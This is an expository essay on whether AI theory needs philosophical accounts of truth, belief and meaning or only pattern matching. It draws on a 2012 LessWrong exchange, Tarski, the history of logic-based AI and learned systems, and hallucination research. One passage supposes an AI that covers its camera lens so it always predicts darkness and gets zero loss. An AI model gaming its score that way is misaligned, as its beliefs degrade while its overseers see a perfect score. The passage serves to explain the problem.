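# Does AI theory need a philosophy of truth, belief and meaning, or only pattern matching and generation?

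## What the dispute is about, and the ideas it uses

Philosophers and logicians have long worked on exact accounts of truth, meaning, belief, rational choice and proof. People who think about artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how much this work matters for building AI systems or developing a theory of them. The engineering-first view holds that engineers can build these systems, and theorists can describe them, without a philosophical account of any of these notions, by focusing on how a system picks up patterns in its input and generates patterns as output. The foundations view holds that the theory needs some of these accounts, especially for an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) that reasons about itself and rewrites its own program. Research along these lines, called agent foundations, seeks mathematical accounts of how an agent should reason, choose and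 trust its own reasoning.

Both positions appear, in unusually blunt form, in an exchange of late 2012 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI.

### The exchange of 2012

In October 2012 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *The Useful Idea of Truth*. It opened a series of posts on the theory of knowledge, which he wrote as groundwork for a later series on open problems in "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is safe and beneficial to people. Yudkowsky draws mainly on the logician Alfred Tarski to explain what it means for a belief to be true, and argues that even an AI with nobody to talk to would benefit from a general concept of truth.

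A commenter called BobTheBob thought this was poor scholarship. Many people besides Tarski had written on truth and meaning, and the post neither cited them nor considered rival views. It also hurried past a question that philosophers take seriously, which is whether the things that are true or false are sentences, abstract propositions or brain states. He argued that anyone who cares about a subject should begin with at least a survey of what specialists have written, because that is a more reliable way to form beliefs than blogging one's own ideas. He called the failure to do so irrational, a pointed criticism because the site was about rationality.

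Yudkowsky replied by asking BobTheBob to name one specific thing, relevant to constructing an AI, that the post should have cited, and to explain what role it would play in a self-modifying AI. He cared only about self-modifying AI here. He had read work on meaning and found it irrelevant to that purpose, unlike work on mathematical proof, a little of which he had cited.

BobTheBob answered Yudkowsky by suggesting two books by W. V. O. Quine and the opening pages of Paul Horwich's *Truth*. He later added titles by Stephen Schiffer and Scott Soames, but he didn't say how an AI would use the ideas in any of them. Another participant suggested that the two had misunderstood each other, since Yudkowsky meant a concept by "thing" and BobTheBob meant a book. That is probably part of the explanation, but BobTheBob also had a principled reason for not naming a concept that an AI would use. He thought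 a theory of AI ought to be "elaborated entirely in terms of pattern matching and generation", and that philosophy and decision theory had next to nothing to contribute to it.

Unexpectedly, the defender of academic philosophy thought that AI had no use for it, while the AI theorist who dismissed the literature thought that he needed to do a little philosophy himself. When a third commenter asked why anybody should care what the bearer of truth is, BobTheBob did not claim any practical benefit. He found the problem interesting but saw no link between it and the problem of how a brain acquires the connections that produce its movements and sounds.

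This position let BobTheBob ask how much philosophy Yudkowsky needed to do. Yudkowsky evidently believed that he had to do some, or he would not have written the posts, but he also believed that he could stop well short of deciding whether sentences, propositions or brain states are the things that are true. "Where the line lies and why is not clear to me", BobTheBob wrote. Yudkowsky did not answer this, and his next reply repeated the demand for something in particular. One commenter did offer a candidate, Michael Lynch's functionalist theory, which holds that truth is a single role that different properties can fill in different subject areas. The commenter said it might suit an AI that had to apply one notion of truth across many domains, but the suggestion went no further.

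BobTheBob returned to the subject in a comment on Yudkowsky's December 2012 post *Mixed Reference*. In the post, Yudkowsky imagines a pile of two apples and a pile of three, and asks what makes it true that the numbers multiply to six. There is no six on the table, and pure mathematics cannot settle the matter either, since someone could take an apple away. He answers that the statement depends on both physical fact and logic, and conjectures that every meaningful statement can eventually be analysed this way. BobTheBob thought this approach ran into well-known problems. For example, a perfect counterfeit is physically identical to a ten-dollar bill but is not one, because of where it came from. And if growers crossed apples with pears to produce a smooth range of fruit, it would be hard to say whether "that is an apple" is true of the one in the middle. He said that Yudkowsky was doing philosophy,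 whatever Yudkowsky preferred to call it, and that someone who was only doing AI should not spend time on such questions. Research on neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of many internal connections) was already making great progress on how people tell things apart, and he asked why that was not enough.

The remark gives the engineering-first view a rival source of answers, which BobTheBob's earlier comments lacked. But an account of how a brain or a network sorts apples from pears explains only the sorting. It doesn't settle whether the fruit in the middle is an apple, as BobTheBob would readily concede, or what an AI would need in order to rewrite itself well, which was Yudkowsky's question.

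In 2012 the two men were arguing about what a future AI designer would have to know, not about a system that existed. *The Useful Idea of Truth* now carries a note for modern readers explaining that the AI in its argument is one that people designed, not a large language model, which is a network that learns from large amounts of text.

### The terms

A *truth condition* is the way the world must be for a sentence or belief to be true. *The Useful Idea of Truth* illustrates this with a test that psychologists give to young children. In the test, Sally hides a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally still believes the marble is in the basket. The truth condition of her belief is that the marble is in the basket. The marble is actually in the box, so her belief is false.

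The *T-schema* is a pattern for stating truth conditions. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, gives the standard example: the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. The general form is "X is true if and only if p", where p stands for a sentence and X for a name of that sentence. In the example, the left side refers to a sentence and the right side is about snow. Such statements can be informative. A person could fail to know that "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white, and Tarski's example looks empty only because both sides are in English.

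Tarski used the schema to test definitions of truth, not as a definition itself. A definition of "true" for a given language is adequate if every instance of the schema follows from it. The first version of Yudkowsky's post said that Tarski *defined* truth by such sentences, and Yudkowsky changed the word to "described" after a commenter who knew the literature pointed out the mistake. The correction slightly supports BobTheBob's advice to read the specialists, but it does little to show that they are relevant to AI, because the post's argument about AI doesn't depend on which verb is used.

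A *proposition* is what a sentence expresses and what a person who accepts the sentence believes. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiß" are two sentences that express one proposition. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are, and Tarski complained that nobody seemed to have made the term quite clear. He applied "true" to sentences because it was convenient, and left others free to extend the notion to beliefs or propositions later. He made a great deal of progress on truth without settling what propositions are, which is the question BobTheBob accused Yudkowsky of ignoring. This shows that the question can wait for some purposes, such as logic, but not that it can wait for AI.

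Philosophers usually treat belief as a *propositional attitude*, a mental state directed at a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives such states the form "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". Someone else may doubt or fear the same thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of believing that the earth moves, which is a belief about the earth whose content is the proposition that it moves.

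The phrase *theory of meaning* covers two projects, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) distinguishes. A semantic theory assigns meanings to the expressions of a language and shows how the meanings of sentences come from the meanings of their words. A simple one might pair the name "Barack Obama" with the man, and pair "is a Democrat" with a function that takes an object and returns "true" if the object is a member of the Democratic Party and "false" otherwise. Applying the function to the man gives the truth value of "Barack Obama is a Democrat". A metasemantic theory identifies the facts about English speakers that make the name stand for that man and not for someone else.

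Sentences about belief show why semantics is harder than the Obama example suggests. Suppose, following an example of Quine's, that every animal with a heart has kidneys and every animal with kidneys has a heart. Call the animals with hearts cordates and the animals with kidneys renates. The two words pick out the same animals, so a theory that records only what words pick out does not distinguish them. Yet John may believe that all cordates are cordates and have no opinion on whether all cordates are renates, in which case swapping one word for the other turns a true report of his beliefs into a false one. Many philosophers conclude that words and sentences have some content beyond what they pick out, and they usually take the content of sentences to be propositions.

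Yudkowsky asked a third question about meaning, which was how to tell whether a sentence has any. He invented the sentence "Elaine is a post-utopian", which literature students might repeat in an exam although it connects with nothing outside the lecture room. He wanted a rule that would count it as meaningless but still allow claims that nobody can ever check, such as that a photon continues to exist after it has traveled too far away to be observed. The encyclopedia calls such rules theories of *meaningfulness* and sets them aside because they do not say what any sentence means or why. This may explain part of the disagreement over BobTheBob's reading list, since someone who wants a test for empty sentences can read a good deal of semantics without finding one.

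*Decision theory* studies the reasoning behind an agent's choices, whether the choice is between a bus and a taxi or about taking up a political career, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* puts it. The orthodox version tells an agent that is unsure how things will turn out to prefer the option with the greatest expected utility. To compute this, take each way things might turn out, multiply its probability by how desirable the option's result would be in that case, and add up the products:

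EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here a is an option, s is a state of the world, P is probability and U is desirability. Suppose that arriving on time is worth 10, arriving late is worth 0, and a taxi costs 3 and is certain to be on time. The taxi's expected utility is 7. A free bus that is on time with probability 0.6 has an expected utility of 6, so the agent should take the taxi. If that probability rises to 0.8, the bus's expected utility is 8 and the agent should take the bus. The theory is as much about belief and desire as about choice, since it specifies how the three should be related.

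A *formal proof* is a list of sentences, each of which either is an axiom (a sentence assumed without proof) or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule of inference. For example, s(n) can stand for the number after n, so that 1 is s(0) and 2 is s(1). If the axioms are n + 0 = n and n + s(m) = s(n + m), then 1 + 1 = 1 + s(0) = s(1 + 0) = s(1) = 2. A program can check each step by the shape of its symbols alone. The main difference between proof and truth in these discussions is that whether a sentence has a proof depends on the axioms and rules, while whether it is true depends on what it is about.

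In *self-modification*, a system changes its own program or builds another system to carry on its work. The resulting system is called the *successor*. For example, a chess program modifies itself when it rewrites its routine for searching through moves and then plays with the new routine.

### Three things that "need" can mean

BobTheBob's question about where the line lies is hard to answer partly because "need" can mean three things, which neither he nor Yudkowsky distinguished.

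It can mean that the system itself must contain the notion, as in the test with Sally's marble. A child who keeps track only of where the marble is will wrongly say that Sally is going to look in the box. To answer correctly, a child or a machine must represent what Sally believes separately from where the marble is.

It can also mean that the builders need a theory of the notion to make the system work. A programmer writing a proof checker needs an exact definition of a formal proof, including every permitted rule, or the checker will accept bad proofs.

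Or it can mean that people need a theory of the notion to know what the system will do. For example, a chemical plant's control system might display "the valve is shut". An operator would like to know whether this sentence reflects a state that also governs how the system handles the valve, or is just the kind of sentence that usually appears at that point in a log. The plant may run well for years before the difference matters, but to find out which is true, she needs at least a rough account of what it would mean for such a system to believe that the valve is shut.

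An argument for one of these claims does not establish another. Most children can pass the marble test from about the age of four, although nobody used a theory of belief to build them. The proof checker's programmer needs the definition, but the program only compares strings of symbols with rules and does not need a general idea of proof. The control system might work perfectly even though its builders never thought about belief, while the operator still has no way to tell how far to trust its sentences.

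If BobTheBob's point about neural networks is right, it supports the conclusion that builders can manage without a theory. It does not show that a trained network will contain nothing like a belief, or that people can predict the network's behavior without asking whether it does. Yudkowsky's argument about the isolated AI is about what the AI should contain, so it does not by itself give builders a reason to read Horwich.

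The three claims nearly merge for an AI that rewrites itself, which is the kind of system Yudkowsky said he cared about. *The Useful Idea of Truth* observes that cats sit on chairs without any general concept of sitting, while a person who wants to design a better chair has to think about sitting as such. A self-rewriting AI is like both the cat and the designer, because it builds its successor and also has to predict what the successor will do. If training and testing are enough for builders, they may be enough for this AI. But if builders need a theory of belief or proof, the AI needs one too, in a form it can apply to itself, and results such as Löb's theorem limit what it can prove about its own proofs.

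## The case for building AI by pattern matching and generation alone

In 2012, BobTheBob proposed that AI theory could deal entirely in pattern matching and generation, but he did not describe a procedure. Developers of large language models now follow one that closely fits his proposal. Its details show which notions they had to define and which they could leave out.

### How a language model learns to continue text

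A language model works on text that a separate program has cut into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model handles each token as a number in a fixed list. Byte-pair encoding, a common way of making the list, starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the two neighboring symbols that occur together most often, so that "the" ends up as one token and a rare surname as several. The method relies only on counting. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), who think that AI needs philosophy, complain in *Making AI Meaningful Again* that the method reduces a sentence to "a series of meaningless signs".

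The network takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token in the list, as an estimate of which one comes next. Training compares these estimates with real text. If the network gave the actual next token a probability of p, its loss at that point is −log p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Over a text of N tokens, the average loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

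where xᵢ is the token in position i and the bar means "given". The training program calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's connection strengths would change L. It then moves all the strengths slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this with more text.

Suppose that the training text contains the words "the capital of Australia is" ten times, followed by "Canberra" seven times and "Sydney" three times. Suppose also that each city is a single token and that nothing earlier in the text helps to tell the cases apart. If the network gives Canberra a probability of p and Sydney the rest, its average loss over the ten cases is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p). With natural logarithms, three possible networks compare like this:

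| Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.935 |

The loss is lowest when p is 0.7, which is how often "Canberra" follows in the text. Canberra is the capital, but a network that gives it a probability of 0.95 has a higher loss than one that gives each city 0.5, and training will push that probability back toward 0.7. To generate text, a program draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The same procedure therefore produces the true answer, "Canberra", about seven times in ten and the false one, "Sydney", about three times in ten.

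The surrounding text usually helps a network predict the next token. An atlas is more likely than an anonymous comment to continue "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", so a network can lower its loss by learning that difference. It may even form a world model, an internal structure from which it predicts how its environment behaves. But the loss still depends only on which tokens occurred and what probabilities the network gave them.

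Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, a scoring procedure gives each a number, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The scores may come from people's ratings, or from a program that checks whether code passes its tests. Truth can affect training this way, because the procedure may compare answers with a key that lists "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. Whoever wrote the key had to know the answer, but nobody had to explain what makes it true.

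A complete description of the procedure therefore mentions tokens, probabilities, connection strengths and scores, and has no place for truth, belief or meaning.

### From programs that reason to programs that learn

The case for the engineering-first view rests mostly on history, because researchers tried the opposite approach first. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) argued that a program able to act intelligently needs a general representation of the world, and that designing such a program requires commitments about what knowledge is and how a program gets it. Their "reasoning program" stores its beliefs, its goals and descriptions of its own subroutines as sentences in a formal logical language. It looks for a strategy that it can prove will achieve its goal, then carries it out. A simpler version, the Missouri program,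 leaves the search to the experimenter. It only checks proofs, and acts once it has a correct proof that it should.

McCarthy and Hayes needed philosophy for this design. A physicist can correctly describe a house as a collection of particles, but a program cannot use that description to store the fact that John is at home, because nobody knows where John's particles are. McCarthy and Hayes therefore distinguished representations that could be correct about the world from representations in which a person or machine can express the facts it has. They also needed an exact sense of "can", because a program that chooses between actions has to treat several of them as open to it, even though it is deterministic and will do only one.

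McCarthy and Hayes rejected a theory of knowledge as too vague unless someone could, at least in principle, build a program that seeks knowledge in accordance with it. Yudkowsky made a similar demand of BobTheBob. They also admitted that builders might avoid the philosophical problems altogether by simulating natural selection, mutating programs in a demanding environment until an intelligent one evolved. They expected their own method to succeed sooner, and they thought the alternative dangerous because a program whose designer did not understand its intelligence "might get out of control". Neural network training is not simulated evolution, but it raises the same worry, because engineers specify a test and a way of improving at it without designing the system that passes.

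In 1978 Hayes proposed that researchers write down people's everyday knowledge of the physical world in first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. Two of the obstacles that McCarthy (1986) listed in *Difficulties with logic approach to AI* help explain why this turned out to be hard. The *frame problem* is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. An axiom saying that moving a cup to the shelf puts it on the shelf does not imply that the cup is still blue or that the door is still shut. The *qualification problem* is that nearly every rule has too many exceptions to list. For example, turning the key starts the car unless the battery is flat, the tank is empty, or the engine is missing.

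McDermott (1987), in *A Critique of Pure Reason*, attacked the project's assumption that a large part of ordinary thinking is deduction. For example, a driver who turns the key and hears only a click concludes that the battery is probably flat, but this does not follow from anything she knows. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with the criticism. McCarthy (1986) responded before the paper appeared in print, in *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason*. He thought that some of McDermott's difficulties were real and others imaginary, and that Hayes's particular plan was on the wrong track. He remained optimistic about logic but allowed that it might take a long time. McCarthy (1996), in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, still held that a robot with human-level intelligence would need a general world view, and that AI needed many ideas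 that only philosophers had studied.

But McDermott's objection is to deduction, and someone could accept all of it and still think that an AI needs an account of belief, perhaps one based on probability. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, went further and gave up the central model of the world. His robots ran many separate routines in parallel, each connecting perception directly to action, and they moved around ordinary offices without supervision. Brooks's title overstates his position. Jordanous (2020), in a retrospective of the same name, quotes his later remark that critics often took him to advocate no representation at all. He opposed the kind that traditional AI took for granted, an objective model in which the machine identifies separate objects and tracks them over time. His robots are good evidence that some useful behavior does not require a central store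 of beliefs, but because he designed their routines by hand, they don't show that a machine can get what it needs from data.

The evidence for learning from data came largely from work on speech and text. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) drew on speech recognition and machine translation to argue that memorization is a good policy when there is a lot of training data. In a post announcing the article, Pereira (2009) urged researchers to stop acting as if their goal were to write "extremely elegant theories". The article also recommended learning from unlabeled data because it is far more plentiful than annotated data, a point that jvangael (2009) welcomed in a blog post of the same title. Next-token training takes this advice nearly to its limit, since every token in a text serves as the label for the tokens before it.

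At a symposium at MIT in 2011, the linguist Noam Chomsky complained that work like this had introduced a notion, new in the history of science, that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". Norvig, in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, agreed that engineering success is not the goal or the measure of science, but took it as "evidence (but not proof)" of a scientifically successful model. His position is milder than BobTheBob's. He thinks people can learn something about language from a system that works, and he describes science as both gathering facts and making theories.

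*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Richard Sutton, a leading researcher on reinforcement learning, is the best-known summary of this history. Sutton recounts that most computer chess researchers tried to exploit human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. Twenty years later, the same thing happened in Go, where programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed methods that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, learned networks replaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders. In each field, built-in knowledge helped at first but later held back progress, while general methods kept improving as computation became cheaper. Sutton concluded that researchers should stop building in their own ideas about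 space, objects or other agents, and should build in only methods that let a system discover such things itself.

Landgrebe and Smith made nearly the opposite forecast in a paper dated thirteen days after Sutton's. They examined the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers had trained on 36 million pairs of English and French sentences. They noted that Google Translate, their main example of this approach, turned "his car and her car" into "his car and his car" when translating it into French and back. They blamed the network's lack of "semantic dimensions" and wanted to supply the missing knowledge with formal ontologies, which are explicit, logically organized catalogs of the kinds of things there are and the relations between them. Sutton's forecast has held up much better, since most current language models are far larger Transformers trained to predict tokens, and they translate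 such phrases without trouble.

### The argument and its weak point

The argument from this record runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers train systems by a procedure that contains no philosophical account of truth, belief, meaning or rational choice.
2. These systems outperform the ones that engineers designed around such accounts.
3. If builders do better without a theory than with it, they do not need it.
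4. AI theory has to cover only what builders need in order to make systems work.

Therefore, AI theory does not need philosophical accounts of these notions.

The claim about the procedure needs some qualification. Its loss function contains a probability and a logarithm, and philosophers helped to work out what probabilities are. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey explained why a person's degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. In information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, −log p is the amount of information in an event with probability p. Reinforcement learning raises the score that a system can expect on average, which is much like the rule of maximizing expected utility. So engineers can use tools that came partly from philosophy, but that doesn't mean they have to study it. A developer can lower L without deciding whether 0.7 is a frequency or a degree of belief.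 Shannon made progress by setting meaning aside as irrelevant to his engineering problem, which supports BobTheBob's view.

The claim about performance is well supported where results can be scored. A chess program wins or loses, and a speech recognizer gets a word right or wrong. All four of Sutton's fields have a measure like this, and training cannot start without one. The record counts heavily against designing systems around a theory of what they should know. Someone who wants a better translation system today has little reason to begin with a theory of meaning. But the record does not favor pattern matching alone, because the 1997 chess program won by working out the consequences of its moves, and learning played little part in it.

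The argument is much weaker where it limits AI theory to what makes systems work. People also want assurance, meaning good grounds for confidence about what a system will do in untested cases. McCarthy and Hayes had this in mind when they worried about evolved programs, and so did McDermott, nine years before his attack on logic. His *Tarskian Semantics* (1978) recommends that the designer of an AI program ask whether each new construct denotes anything definite and whether each new rule is true. A designer who cannot answer cannot foresee every interaction between the new parts and the old ones.

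One programmer might write a rule that adds the symbol FLU to a patient's record whenever the patient has a fever, to mean that flu is possible. Another might write a rule that prescribes a drug whenever the record contains FLU, taking it to mean that the patient has flu. Each rule does what its author intended, but together they prescribe the drug to patients whose fever comes from sunstroke. If the programmers had agreed on what FLU denotes, they would have caught the mistake before it affected a patient. A trained network has millions or billions of connection strengths, and nobody has agreed on what any of them denotes.

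Landgrebe and Smith add that such a network gives no warning when its input is unlike its training data, whereas older rule-based programs report their failures. This claim is too general, because engineers can build detectors for unfamiliar inputs. By default, however, networks give no such warning, and better average performance does not remove the problem.

A defender of the engineering-first view can reply that assurance comes from more testing, and that nobody has shown philosophers could provide it faster. The reply is reasonable when a system's users can say in advance what a good result would be.

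### Alfred, and what his critics answer

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) responds to a version of this view that the two philosophers had heard from AI developers. The developers were friendly and had many helpful conversations with them, but regarded their questions as lunchtime entertainment at best. The book represents this attitude through a character called Alfred, who builds AI systems and welcomes any mathematics that lowers his error rates.

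The book's main example is an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which takes in a loan applicant's financial records and social media activity and outputs a number between 1 and 1,000. Engineers trained it to match the scores human assessors gave in millions of old cases. An applicant named Lucie gets 550, the bank turns her down, and she wants to know what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her all of the network's roughly 150,000 connections and the output of any unit, but none of this answers her question. Alfred thinks it needs no answer. In his view, talk about what the number means is just loose talk, and the bank should take the number into account because it comes from reliable software.

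A philosopher then asks Alfred about SkinVision, a program that evaluates photographs of moles. A doctor sees a printout that gives a 73% chance of malignancy and schedules surgery. Alfred first suggests that all the meaning comes from the doctor. But the printout already matches what the doctor goes on to say, so he then suggests that the meaning comes from the programmer. Suppose, though, that the programmer had changed the display so that the same result produced the words "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". If the programmer's choice of words determined what the output meant, SkinVision would then be legal software. Alfred finds this absurd, because the network's training made it a medical detector, whatever appears on the screen.

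Alfred concedes a good deal with this reply, because it is a small metasemantic theory, on which training settles what an output stands for. Cappelen and Dever develop a theory that also appeals to a system's causal history. Alfred's version is also too simple. Suppose that doctors usually lay a ruler beside a worrying mole before they photograph it. A network trained on their pictures could score well by detecting rulers, and its training history alone would not settle whether it is detecting malignant moles with some mistakes or detecting rulers accurately. Alfred can discover the problem without philosophers' help by testing the network on harmless moles with rulers beside them. But to count the results as errors, he has to treat the output as being about malignancy, an idea he dismissed as loose talk. He therefore needs the ordinary notion of what an output is about, though perhaps not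 a philosopher's theory of it.

Alfred's stronger argument compares his systems to hammers. He wants his pedestrian detector to make drivers swerve, and eventually to make the car swerve by itself. As long as nobody gets hit, he doesn't care what its beep means. The philosopher objects that people use SkinVision to learn something, which is not how they use a hammer, and that a passenger has to be able to tell a car where to go. Alfred answers that a finished car might simply take people where they ought to be, and that doctors and drivers are links in a causal chain, where the right output causes the right action. The philosopher grants that someone could think this way, but says they could also ignore what people believe and treat them as obstacles to steer around, and surely something would be lost. If talk of content is as indispensable for AI systems as it is for people, it deserves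 careful study in both cases, and Alfred agrees to hear more.

Cappelen and Dever say that they have not refuted Alfred, and they don't want him to return to the methods of McCarthy and Hayes. Philosophers of language study content that they find "in the wild", in people whose brains nobody designed, and don't try to build a formal semantics into those people. In the same way, developers could keep their present training methods and investigate afterwards what the resulting states are about. Sutton's lesson is no objection to this, since it concerns what developers build into a system. But Cappelen and Dever don't promise Alfred lower error rates, and where he can describe the right action and test for it, he can reasonably carry on as before.

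He cannot do that in a case the philosopher raises late in the conversation, in which an advanced system reshapes the categories its builders trained it to track. Its original training would then be a poor guide to what its states and outputs stand for. The philosopher sees no reason to be confident, without some notion of their content, that the system is still taking people where they ought to go. Alfred complains that the discussion is getting extremely speculative and goes back to talking about pedestrians. But Yudkowsky's self-modifying AI could well change its categories in this way.

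## What a concept of truth does in an AI system

Alfred can ignore questions of meaning as long as he can test what his systems do. Yudkowsky begins his argument about truth with an AI that also works well without a concept of truth, and asks what it would lack.

### The isolated AI

*The Useful Idea of Truth* first separates beliefs from reality. A man who is sure he can fly may step off a cliff expecting to be safe. His belief determines what he expects, but something else determines what happens to him. Since expectations sometimes fail, he needs one name for whatever produces his predictions and another for whatever produces the results.

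This does not yet give him a use for the word "true", which is for comparing the two. The T-schema lets a speaker remove the word from any particular remark. For example, "Jane believes the sky is blue, and that's true" becomes "Jane believes 'the sky is blue'; also, the sky is blue", which conveys the same information.

Yudkowsky then imagines an AI that works alone and never argues with anyone. Its designers built it to talk about beliefs and things, but never about truth. It can report that it assigns a 98% probability to its being daytime and cloudless. It also believes that, if it is daytime and cloudless, its camera has a 99.9% chance of detecting blue outside the window, and it knows that writing a different belief into its memory won't change what the camera detects. Someone then ships the computer to another continent, where the camera detects the purple-black of night. The AI discovers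 that it had stored a high probability of daytime when it was night, and it replaces that belief, all without using "true" or "false".

An AI without the word "true" cannot make certain general statements. Yudkowsky's main example is that true beliefs are more likely than false ones to lead to correct predictions, so an agent that gives more credence to hypotheses that predict well should gradually get a more accurate picture of the world. Without the word, the AI would have to go through an endless list of individual cases. If it believes "it is night" and it is night, its predictions will tend to be right, and the same holds if it believes "the marble is in the box" and the marble is in the box.

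The obstacle is logical. Each item on the list contains the same sentence twice, first in quotation marks, as the name of something the AI believes, and then without them, as a claim about the night or the marble. In standard logic, the x in "for every x" can replace a name but not a whole claim. The word "true" turns the name of a sentence back into a claim, which makes the generalization possible: for every sentence x, if the AI believes x and x is true, its predictions will tend to be right. A logic with variables for whole sentences could do this too, so the AI needs either the word "true" or another device with the same effect.

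### What the critics added

In a comment on his own post, Yudkowsky called his view the correspondence theory, which says a belief is true when it corresponds to the facts. The commenter who corrected him about Tarski also objected to this. Supporters of most theories of truth say their theory implies the T-sentences (the instances of the T-schema), so the T-sentences are no reason to prefer the correspondence theory.

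The T-sentences also make a poor definition. The commenter compared them to a definition of "Emperor of Rome" that lists all the emperors. The list picks out the right people, but it implies that nobody else could have held the office. Similarly, the T-sentences sort actual sentences correctly but don't specify what would have been true if the world or the language had been different. If "snow is white" meant that grass is green, the sentence would still be true and snow would still be white, so the T-sentence would hold. But the sentence would be true because of the color of grass, not the color of snow.

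Tarski's own definition of truth starts from what he called satisfaction. An object satisfies "x is white" if it is white, and it satisfies "x is white or x is cold" if it satisfies at least one of the two parts. Rules like this cover sentences of any length, but they don't explain what it is for a simple word like "white" to apply to a thing. Many correspondence theorists hope a theory of reference will explain this.

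*Deflationists* think that the T-schema is all there is to say about truth. They also explain why languages have the word "true". Quine pointed out that we can generalize from "Tom is mortal" and "Dick is mortal" by talking about people, but to generalize from "snow is white or it isn't" and "Tom is mortal or he isn't" we have to talk about sentences, and say that every sentence of that form is true. Horwich likewise holds that the concept of truth exists to express such generalizations. Another commenter noticed the similarity to Yudkowsky's argument, but suspected that these philosophers would call the word a linguistic convenience, while Yudkowsky wanted to discuss how people come to have accurate beliefs.

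BobTheBob's reading list included Quine and Horwich, so he could have answered Yudkowsky's challenge by saying that truth is a device for generalizing, and that a self-modifying AI would use it to state rules about its own beliefs. That would have been a good answer, and it would have shown that Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need the correspondence theory, since an AI with a deflationist's concept of truth could state every rule in the post.

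An AI that can state a general rule about truth may still be unable to prove it. Tarski observed that a theory whose only axioms about truth are the T-sentences can prove very few general claims about truth. This matters little for Yudkowsky's example, because the AI can use its own record as evidence that true beliefs predict better. It would matter more for an AI trying to prove that its reasoning is sound. Tarski's undefinability theorem adds a further limit, since it shows that a sufficiently rich language cannot contain a truth predicate for all of its own sentences.

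### Whether the system or its designers need the concept

Yudkowsky shows that an agent needs a concept of truth to express certain rules, but it doesn't follow that an agent needs the concept to benefit from them. Evolution improved animals' eyes although no animal could state that accurate vision is useful. Similarly, training improves a language model's predictions, although neither the training program nor the model has to contain a general statement about true beliefs. In these cases the concept is useful, at most, to someone designing the procedure or explaining why it works.

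The isolated AI could even choose between two ways of forming beliefs without a concept of truth. It might run two forecasting routines for a thousand days and keep the one with the lower average loss. This procedure takes only a few lines of code and is a good way to improve forecasts.

But suppose the AI can also alter its camera. If it covers the lens, it can predict darkness every day with complete confidence and always be right, so its loss falls to zero. Its beliefs about the weather get worse, because it no longer receives evidence about it. Engineers can forbid it to touch the lens, but they would be relying on their own understanding of the difference between a good score and an accurate belief, and they would have to foresee every other way the AI could get a good score without accurate beliefs. An AI that could state its aim as having true beliefs about the world could at least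 recognize that covering the lens doesn't serve that aim.

The argument therefore applies to the system itself only when the system reasons about which changes would make its beliefs more accurate, as its designers otherwise would. When a system improves by trial and error under a fixed test, the argument shows at most that whoever chooses the test needs a concept of truth.

### Why true training text still yields falsehoods

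Language models are a harder case for the engineering-first view. Their developers want them to produce true statements, but the training loss rewards them for repeating people's mistakes, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia. The obvious remedy is to remove false statements from the training text.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this would not be enough. They define a *hallucination* as a plausible falsehood. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

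Their proof compares writing statements with judging them. They divide all plausible strings of text into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text comes only from V. The judging task, which they call "Is-It-Valid", presents a string that is equally likely to be a piece of genuine text or a randomly chosen error, and asks which it is. Any language model can do this task, because it gives every string a probability. It accepts a string if the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. The result is

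error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model writes strings it would accept and how often such strings occur in genuine text.

Twice the error rate in judging equals the share of genuine text that the model rejects plus the share of possible errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted cannot exceed the model's probability of generating one of them. The model generates rejected strings as often as they occur in genuine text, to within δ. Each rejected valid string has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together these strings account for at most |V|/|E| of the probability of generating a rejected string, and the rest falls on errors.

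Training tends to make δ small. If the model wrote accepted strings too often or too rarely, the training program could reduce the loss just by scaling their probabilities down or up. A model with a small δ is *calibrated* in a weak sense, like a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches how often it rains.

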